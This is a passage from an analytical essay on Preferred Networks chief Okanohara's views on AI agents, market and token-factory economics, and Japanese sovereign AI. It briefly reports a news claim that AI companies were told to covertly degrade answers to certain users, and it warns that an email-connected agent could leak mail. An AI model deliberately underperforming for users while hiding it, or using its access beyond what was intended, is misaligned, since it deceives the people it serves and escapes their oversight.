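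He gave as much attention to the "harness", which is the data, tools and permissions around the model. An agent uses whatever it can open and treats a confidential file like a public web page, so a company has to decide beforehand what the agent may see and do. His example of getting this wrong was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and chat accounts. He called it convenient but very dangerous. The access that lets it answer all of someone's email also lets it send any of that email to a stranger.

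Finally, people should check the work as it happens and be able to step in. The agent needs a way to report clearly what it is doing, and Okanohara pointed to AGENTS.md, a text file of instructions that coding agents read before they start. This conflicts somewhat with his praise for AutoResearch, which runs all night without asking anyone. But the risks differ, because an agent that edits a training program overnight can waste some computing time, while one with access to a company's accounts can do damage before anyone notices.

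The advice is sound, but Okanohara did not estimate how much work the checking takes. Even if an agent finishes in an evening a task that takes a person 12 hours, somebody still has to read the result.

### What a programmer's assistant is worth

That cost is also missing from his estimate of the market for AI programming assistants. He said these assistants already accounted for more than half of the demand for language models. He started from a price of 8 dollars an hour, which comes to 1,600 dollars a month at 8 hours a day and 25 days a month. He converted this to 240,000 yen, at 150 yen to the dollar. That is 2.88 million yen a year per programmer, or about 75 trillion yen for the world's 26 million programmers.

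The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on what goes into it:

| Change to Okanohara's assumptions | Yearly market |
|---|---|
| None | 75 trillion yen |
| 20 working days a month | 60 trillion yen |
| Only programmers in the United States and Japan | 17 trillion yen |
| One programmer in ten, or a tenth of the hours | 7.5 trillion yen |
| Price falls to a hundredth, same hours | 0.75 trillion yen |

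Okanohara gave the 7.5 trillion himself and estimated the market at between a few trillion and tens of trillions of yen. Every programmer in the world would have to pay 19,200 dollars a year to reach the full figure, which is more than many of them earn.

The price of AI matters most. If it falls at least a hundredfold a year, in line with the cost trend Okanohara describes, the market will shrink unless programmers buy far more AI or keep moving to better models. They might well do both, since an agent can work more than eight hours a day and one person can run several.

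The sales figures in his slides allow a rough check. In February 2026, OpenAI's annualized sales were 24 billion dollars and Anthropic's were 14 billion, together about 5.7 trillion yen. If half of that came from programming, the two companies' programming sales were about 3 trillion yen a year, approaching his lower figure. The 75 trillion is better read as an upper limit.

### What a gigawatt is worth

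Okanohara's second calculation treats a data centre as a "token factory", which takes in electricity and turns out tokens for sale. Using figures from a talk at GTC 2026, the conference of the chip company Nvidia, he said that one gigawatt can run a million GPUs and produce 23 trillion tokens a day. At 6 dollars per million tokens, sales are

23,000,000 million tokens × $6 = $138 million a day

$138 million × 365 ≈ $50 billion a year

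or 7.5 trillion yen. He added that the numbers depend on the price and the model and are only a guide.

Each GPU would have to produce about 266 tokens per second, day and night. The actual rate depends on the model, because larger models need more computation per token. Prices vary even more. At the ends of Okanohara's price range, 0.10 and 25 dollars, the same output would bring in 0.8 billion or 210 billion dollars a year. The real spread is probably narrower, because the cheap tokens come from small models, which produce more tokens per watt.

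The factory also has to sell everything it makes. Okanohara estimated that large AI services handle tens of trillions of tokens a day or more, but that only about 10 trillion go to paying customers outside the companies. One gigawatt of capacity would produce more than twice that paid amount. He expected supply to remain the bottleneck, but noted that demand comes in waves and suggested using the hours when users are asleep for materials research, a field in which PFN sells a simulator.

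With sales of 50 billion dollars a year, the factory earns about 5.75 dollars per kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour costs 15 cents, electricity takes up less than 3% of sales. The difficulty is getting a gigawatt of power at all, and an owner who can't get more can grow only by producing more tokens from the same supply. Okanohara concluded that tokens per unit of electricity matter most. His conclusion follows from the calculation, and it is also the argument for buying PFN's chips.

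### AI as infrastructure

The token factory is a literal version of Okanohara's most consistent theme, that AI is becoming social infrastructure. At CEDEC in 2023 he said that AI was moving to the centre of society and daily life. In February 2024 he opened the education ministry talk with a slide on AI as social infrastructure. Two years later, in Gakusei Shinbun's *Transforming AI into an infrastructure that supports society*, he told a student reporter that PFN wanted AI to become like electricity and water.

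In the February 2024 talk he also expected AI, once fully adopted, to add more than 2,000 terawatt-hours a year to the world's electricity use. About 230 one-gigawatt token factories running constantly would use that much. If each sold 50 billion dollars' worth of tokens a year, their combined sales would be about 11 trillion dollars, a tenth of the world output that PwC projected for 2030. Prices seem more likely to fall a long way before then. Electricity and water are cheap, and the companies that supply them usually earn modest profits under public regulation. Okanohara compares AI to these utilities to show how widely people will depend on it and doesn't discuss what the comparison implies for the seller.

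He says Japan in particular needs this infrastructure because it is short of workers. He told the student newspaper that AI should support rural areas and the occupations that can't find enough people. Figures in the labour ministry's *我が国の労働力の現状と将来の労働力需給の推計* (2026) ("Japan's labour force today and projections of supply and demand") imply that the population aged 15 to 64 will fall from about 75 million in 2020 to 45 million in 2070. The Cabinet Office reported in its 2026 white paper that the sense of labour shortage remains at its highest since the bubble economy around 1990.

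But Japan isn't short of the workers that language models replace most easily. According to Noishi, clerical jobs had only 0.44 openings per applicant, against nearly 2 for manual work, and the economy ministry expects a surplus of about 4.4 million clerical workers by 2040. Hoshino (2026), in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* ("Whose jobs will AI take?"), scored occupations by how much of their work AI could do and projected labour supply and demand to 2050. Without AI, Japan would lack 15.7 million workers. With software AI alone, it would have 8.2 million too many workers in some occupations, mainly office work, and 5.5 million too few in others, such as care, construction, farming and driving.

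This makes the shortage a much better argument for physical AI than for chatbots. Despite the subtitle of the April 2026 talk, Okanohara's slides contain little on physical AI beyond a title page and a page of PFN products. By his figures, PFN's Kachaka robots made up 48% of the autonomous transport robots in Japan. He also showed a small PLaMo model that finds objects in pictures, such as a box with a red tag on the left of the top shelf. It scored 85.2 on a visual task where Qwen3, a far larger Chinese model, scored 81.6. A robot would still have to pick up the box after the model found it. In 2024 he had shown how a language model could turn a spoken request into commands for Kachaka.

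In a CNBC interview carried by NBC San Diego, Okanohara said that digital AI gets results with users relatively easily, while real-world problems take longer. Nishikawa estimated that going from joint research to a product takes three to five years. Preferred Networks (PFN) had invested in T2, a self-driving truck company, partly because drivers are getting scarce, and avoided ordinary cars because too many competitors were working on them. In June 2026, PFN and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries began working together on social infrastructure, two months before they signed their capital alliance.

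If physical AI spreads, it could more than make up for Japan's labor shortage. Hoshino projects that with both software and physical AI, Japan would have 13.4 million more workers than it needs by 2050.

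## Why Japan should build its own AI, and which risks Okanohara names

In 2024, Okanohara hoped for Japanese companies that scale alone would no longer decide the race. This came partly true. Other companies closed much of the gap to the American leaders, but most of them were Chinese. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) lists strong models that four Chinese companies released around mid-2026: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

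In April 2026 Okanohara told the finance ministry's institute that China was a few months behind the United States in AI, and that Japan, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates were about a year behind. He also argued that day for sovereign AI, meaning that a country controls its own AI data, models, computing and governance, and his argument didn't depend on Japan winning the AI race.

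### The case against

Okanohara started with the objections to Japan building its own AI. Anyone can pay for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the price isn't high for what they do. Anyone can also download good open models, such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Nvidia's Nemotron. Building a leading model costs tens to hundreds of billions of yen, and it may still turn out worse than the free ones.

Some Japanese companies had already given up building their own models for these reasons. A developer writes in *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a thread on an open-source forum, that their company once built models almost as good as GPT-3.5 but, like many others in Japan, switched to using or improving Western models because that was more efficient. A single forum post can't establish how common this was, but it describes the alternative Okanohara has to argue against, in which a company takes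 an open model, trains it further on Japanese text and runs it on its own computers.

He gave six answers, and most of them work much better against renting a closed American model than against adapting an open one.

### Supply and know-how

Okanohara's first reason for Japan to build its own AI is that it should be able to keep using AI if foreign suppliers change their terms. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model, which was very capable in cybersecurity, and he suspected that many future models would stay private too. The Pentagon, in a dispute with Anthropic, had for a time labelled Claude a "supply chain risk" and excluded it. American officials were also considering requiring countries that buy AI chips in bulk to invest in the United States.

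The worry is reasonable. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* reports another case of a government influencing who gets a model and when. In September 2026 the technology news site Digitimes reported in a headline that US security agencies had told AI companies to secretly degrade their answers to users suspected of copying models for China. Japan wasn't the target, but a provider could do the same to any customer.

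An open model solves part of this problem, since nobody can take back weights that a company has already downloaded. But its developer can stop publishing new versions, leaving Japan with a model that falls further behind every month. Okanohara's example about chips supports his case less well, because a Japanese model trained on American GPUs depends on the same imports. PFN's own chips reduce that dependence but don't end it. TSMC in Taiwan makes the first two generations, and PFN is developing a later one for Samsung's factories. PFN also has a preliminary agreement on domestic infrastructure with the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus and the cloud company Sakura Internet.

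The second answer, that Japan must keep the ability to develop models, is the best of the six. A team that only adapts open models learns the later stages of training, but not how to prepare trillions of tokens or find out why a change meant to improve the model made it worse. Okanohara told language researchers in March 2024 that such failures are common, and that results can change again as models get larger. If developers stopped releasing open models, such a team couldn't quickly gain that experience with money and computers alone.

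However, this is an argument for building AI as insurance, which doesn't require the most expensive models. A country could keep its engineers in practice by regularly training medium-sized models from scratch, without trying to match OpenAI. Okanohara told the education ministry in May 2024 that researchers could do competitive work without building giant models.

Tanabe, an economist at Daiwa Institute of Research, reaches a similar position from outside the AI industry. *世界が再注目、実現に動き出すソブリンAI* ("Sovereign AI: the world takes another look"; Tanabe, 2025) supports domestic development for security, technical independence, industry and culture, and points out that only one of the companies chosen for Japan's government cloud is Japanese. Tanabe wants Japan to have a domestic option while still using foreign technology, rather than become fully self-sufficient, and says open models make that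 option easier to develop. Tanabe also doubts that private companies can pay for this alone, since even a technically superior product may not bring predictable income.

### Secrets and bias

Okanohara's third answer is closed operation, in which a ministry or company runs the model on its own machines and no text leaves its premises. He noted that Anthropic had published a large-scale analysis of its users' requests. Such analysis differs from reading one customer's secrets, but both require the provider to have access to the text. Isono and Kumagai (2026), in *日本と ASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき非覇権型 AI協力の枠組み* ("A non-hegemonic framework for AI cooperation between Japan, ASEAN and the Global South"), give a second example. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that people linked to China had tried to use ChatGPT to manipulate election information. OpenAI withheld their names, but Isono and Kumagai think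 users may now worry that a provider could publish their activity for political reasons.

An open model on a private server protects secrets just as well as a model built from scratch, but with the latter, the model's origins are also known. In the 2025 presentation *Preferred NetworksのAIガバナンスへの取り組み* ("Preferred Networks' work on AI governance"), Oono says that PLaMo has no outside licence restrictions and no unclear points in its development. In *AI時代における新しいインフラ投資への期待* ("Hopes for new infrastructure investment in the AI era"), Preferred Networks (2026) told the communications ministry about a bill of materials for AI, which lists everything that went into training a model. A defence contractor might pay for that information, though a company that sorts customer complaints probably wouldn't.

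The label "domestic" doesn't guarantee any of this. Isono and Kumagai recount press reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese internet company Rakuten announced in March 2026, may have run on a Chinese open model. They say careless use of the word has damaged trust in the whole industry. Even a truly Japanese model can depend on an American company to reach customers. PFN sells PLaMo through Amazon's Bedrock marketplace as well as directly, according to Preferred Networks' *Generative AI foundation models*.

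On bias, Okanohara said that some users want AI without the slant of a particular country or ideology. As examples of such slant, Tanabe cites DeepSeek's model, which avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and American models, which tend to reflect Western assumptions because most of their training text is English. But Okanohara also wanted a model that upholds Japan's social norms, which is a national slant too. His argument is easier to defend if it means that Japanese users should be able to choose a model with a Japanese slant.

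### Will foreign models narrow the Japanese language?

Okanohara argued that developers have to include a considerable amount of Japanese text in training if models are to preserve the variety of Japanese expression. A language model writes what its training makes probable, so one trained on little Japanese would probably learn common phrasing much better than unusual phrasing. People who write with it would then pass the narrower Japanese on to their readers, and eventually to the next model's training data.

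Ohtake (2025), in *Research and development of large language models*, argues more broadly that wide use of foreign models trained on little Japanese data puts Japan's cultural uniqueness at risk. Ohtake writes about the work of NICT, a national research institute that has a stake in the question. NICT agreed in September 2025 to build domestic generative AI with PFN and Sakura Internet, and contributes a collection of more than 70 billion Japanese web pages.

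The concern is plausible, but Okanohara's slides contain no measurement of the narrowing. Even a small share of a very large collection can contain a lot of Japanese text. PFN's own method could cause some of the same problem, because its training data include large amounts of synthetic text. If a model wrote that text, it probably favoured common phrasing too. NICT's web pages are a better remedy, but someone could also use them to train an open foreign model further.

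Okanohara's AI EXPO slides contain a rough comparison of the two approaches, using scores on Jaster, a common set of Japanese language tests:

| Model | How it was made | Jaster score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's closed model | 0.77 |
| PLaMo-100B | From scratch by PFN, training unfinished | 0.71 |
| Swallow 70B | Meta's open Llama 2, trained further on Japanese | 0.68 |
| StableBeluga2 | Llama 2, fine-tuned without a focus on Japanese | 0.67 |

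PFN's larger model scored only 0.03 higher on Jaster than the adapted one, though Okanohara expected it to improve over the rest of its training. Swallow's further Japanese training seems to have barely changed the score. This suggests Jaster is a poor test of what Okanohara cares about, since a model can choose the right answer and still write dull, uniform Japanese.

### The digital deficit

Okanohara's remaining reason for Japan to build its own AI is the digital deficit, Japan's net payments abroad for services such as cloud computing, software and AI. The shares below are his estimates of where the money goes when a Japanese customer buys access to a language model. The last column follows from who receives each share.

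| Part of the spending | Share | What would keep it in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 25% | A Japanese company offering its own model or an open one |
| AI chips, without manufacturing | 28% | Chips designed in Japan |
| Chip manufacturing | 12% | A chip factory in Japan |
| Cloud company | 15% | A Japanese cloud company |
| Electricity | 10% | A data centre in Japan |
| Cooling and power equipment | 7% | A data centre in Japan, with local suppliers |
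| Land and buildings | 3% | A data centre in Japan |

He concluded that only 20 to 30% stays in the country, even when the data centre is there. The table gives about the same result. Electricity, equipment, land and buildings come to 20%, and using a Japanese cloud company would raise this to 35%. The true figure may be lower, because Japan imports most of the fuel for its power stations.

Okanohara warned that his estimate, which he pieced together from press reports and DeepSeek's published material, could be far off. Its figures also don't quite agree. He put the gross margin on AI chips at 80 to 90%, but if the chips cost 12 to make and sell for 28 more than that, the margin is 70%.

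Even as a rough guide, the table weakens the case for training a Japanese model. If a Japanese company supplied the model on a Japanese cloud, about 60% of the money would stay in the country. The share would be the same if the company had downloaded the model from China for free, and it would save the cost of pre-training, much of which also goes on imported chips. Chips are the largest remaining item, and using Japanese-designed ones made abroad would raise the share to 88%, so the digital deficit is a better argument for PFN's chips than for PLaMo.

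### How good PLaMo is and who buys it

PFN or its partners produced most of the evidence for PLaMo's quality. In July 2025 Oono, who is responsible for AI governance at PFN, reported that PLaMo had passed GPT-4 on Jaster. PFN had released the commercial version, PLaMo Prime, in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, which OpenAI had already replaced. In April 2026 Okanohara said PLaMo performed about as well as the best foreign models on JFBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions in Japanese. PFN told the communications ministry that it had built JFBench itself. It uses the test to improve PLaMo, and foreign developers had little reason to prepare for it. The result may still be right, but an outside test would be much more convincing.

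Translation is PFN's best-documented success with the government. The Digital Agency announced in *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"* that its staff would start using PFN's translation model in December 2025, with other ministries to follow from 2026. It praised the model's handling of official vocabulary and long texts but gave no scores. Translation suits a small developer because it depends more on good Japanese than on the broad problem-solving ability of a frontier model. By October 2026, PFN was calling the newest version of the model "frontier-class" in the title of *plamo-3-translate*.

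The agency also had reasons other than quality. It called domestic models essential for using AI safely in government, and wanted officials' use of them to help improve the models' accuracy. Its decision therefore shows demand for Japanese models, but is weaker evidence that they are better.

Public money supports Preferred Networks (PFN) in other ways too. The company won a place in each of the first three rounds of GENIAC, the economy ministry's programme for developers of foundation models. The Japan News' *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* (2025) reported a further plan to support a Japanese model and reduce reliance on the United States and China. In February 2026 PFN asked the communications ministry to consider making the state a "launch customer", an early buyer that helps a new technology become established. Two months later Okanohara presented his case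 to the research institute of the finance ministry, which draws up the national budget.

In the same talk, he listed among AI's business opportunities "coloured" tokens, meaning AI output that customers value because a particular country or company produces it. PFN can therefore charge for the sovereignty that Okanohara recommends as policy. This gives him a reason to pass over cheaper ways of getting the same protection, especially adapted open models, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

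### The risks of 2026

Okanohara described the year before the April 2026 talk as the one in which the risks of AI became real. Besides the dangers of relying on closed models, his slide lists complaints about Nvidia's and Anthropic's training data, providers looking at conversations, and biased models from countries other than China. It also lists the use of generative AI in defence, citing Palantir and Claude Code, and the risks of AI agents in decision-making, citing the Iran war. He gave only keywords for most of these, so the slides don't show what he thinks went wrong.

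At the language researchers' meeting in 2024, Okanohara said that commercial models appeared to be trained on a good deal of material from textbooks and other books, and asked whether Japanese developers could use it too.

PFN has since moved closer to the military uses on his list. On 31 August 2026 it signed its capital alliance with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which makes equipment for aviation, defence and space. In their announcement, the two companies say they want to make machines and systems more intelligent and autonomous. They don't mention weapons, and they say safe use in infrastructure and national security requires people to understand and control how the AI works.

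The alliance fits the supply argument, because a defence manufacturer can hardly rely on a model that a foreign government might cut off. It also gives Okanohara a financial interest in a use of AI that he had listed as a risk in April. Mitsubishi Heavy's 10 billion yen is a large sum for PFN but, by Okanohara's estimate, wouldn't pay for even one leading model. PFN has also looked abroad for money. In the interview carried by NBC San Diego, Nishikawa said there were limits to what the company could do in Japan alone.

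### The risks he leaves out

The risks Okanohara names mostly concern who controls AI and what they use it for. In his May 2024 slides for the education ministry, his April 2026 slides and his interview with Gakusei Shinbun, he doesn't discuss humans losing all control of AI systems or people using them to cause a catastrophe. He also takes no position in these sources on how governments should regulate AI, although he introduced himself in both talks as a member of the panel for Japan's AI guidelines for business.

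In 2024, Okanohara discussed safety as a technical matter. He listed theoretical guarantees of safety among research topics, alongside better memory and alternatives to the Transformer. He said that developers who control their training data can remove harmful material, and that as AI takes over judging data, people need a way to teach it human-centred standards. He also promised that PFN would check the safety of its 100-billion-parameter model with academics before releasing it.

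Okanohara came closest to discussing catastrophic misuse in 2026, when he mentioned Mythos. He used the example to argue that Japan might lose access to the best models, though a model's skill at cyberattacks is a reason for caution about releasing it. He presented AutoResearch without warning about where self-improving AI could lead, but he advised people to monitor agents while they work.

He may have said more aloud than he put on his slides, and finance officials had probably come to hear about the economy. PFN's internal rules go further than the slides. Oono says they cover the misuse of expert knowledge and the use of AI for crime, and require each project to record which safeguards it can apply and why. A committee headed by the chief executive oversees the risks. If PFN has kept that arrangement, Okanohara now heads the committee.

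The omissions matter because building models in Japan would help with many of the risks Okanohara lists but not with the ones he leaves out, since a model that nobody could control would be just as dangerous wherever it was built.

Isono and Kumagai, who work at a government-affiliated institute for research on developing economies, think Japan should focus on institutions, safety and cultural fit because it can lead there but not in the race to build foundation models. They published this eight days before Okanohara's talk. Their plan is a serious alternative to his because both need AI engineers, and Japan has a limited number of them. But people who have never trained a large model will find it harder to judge whether someone else's is safe, so Isono and Kumagai's plan also needs some of the know-how that Okanohara wants to keep.
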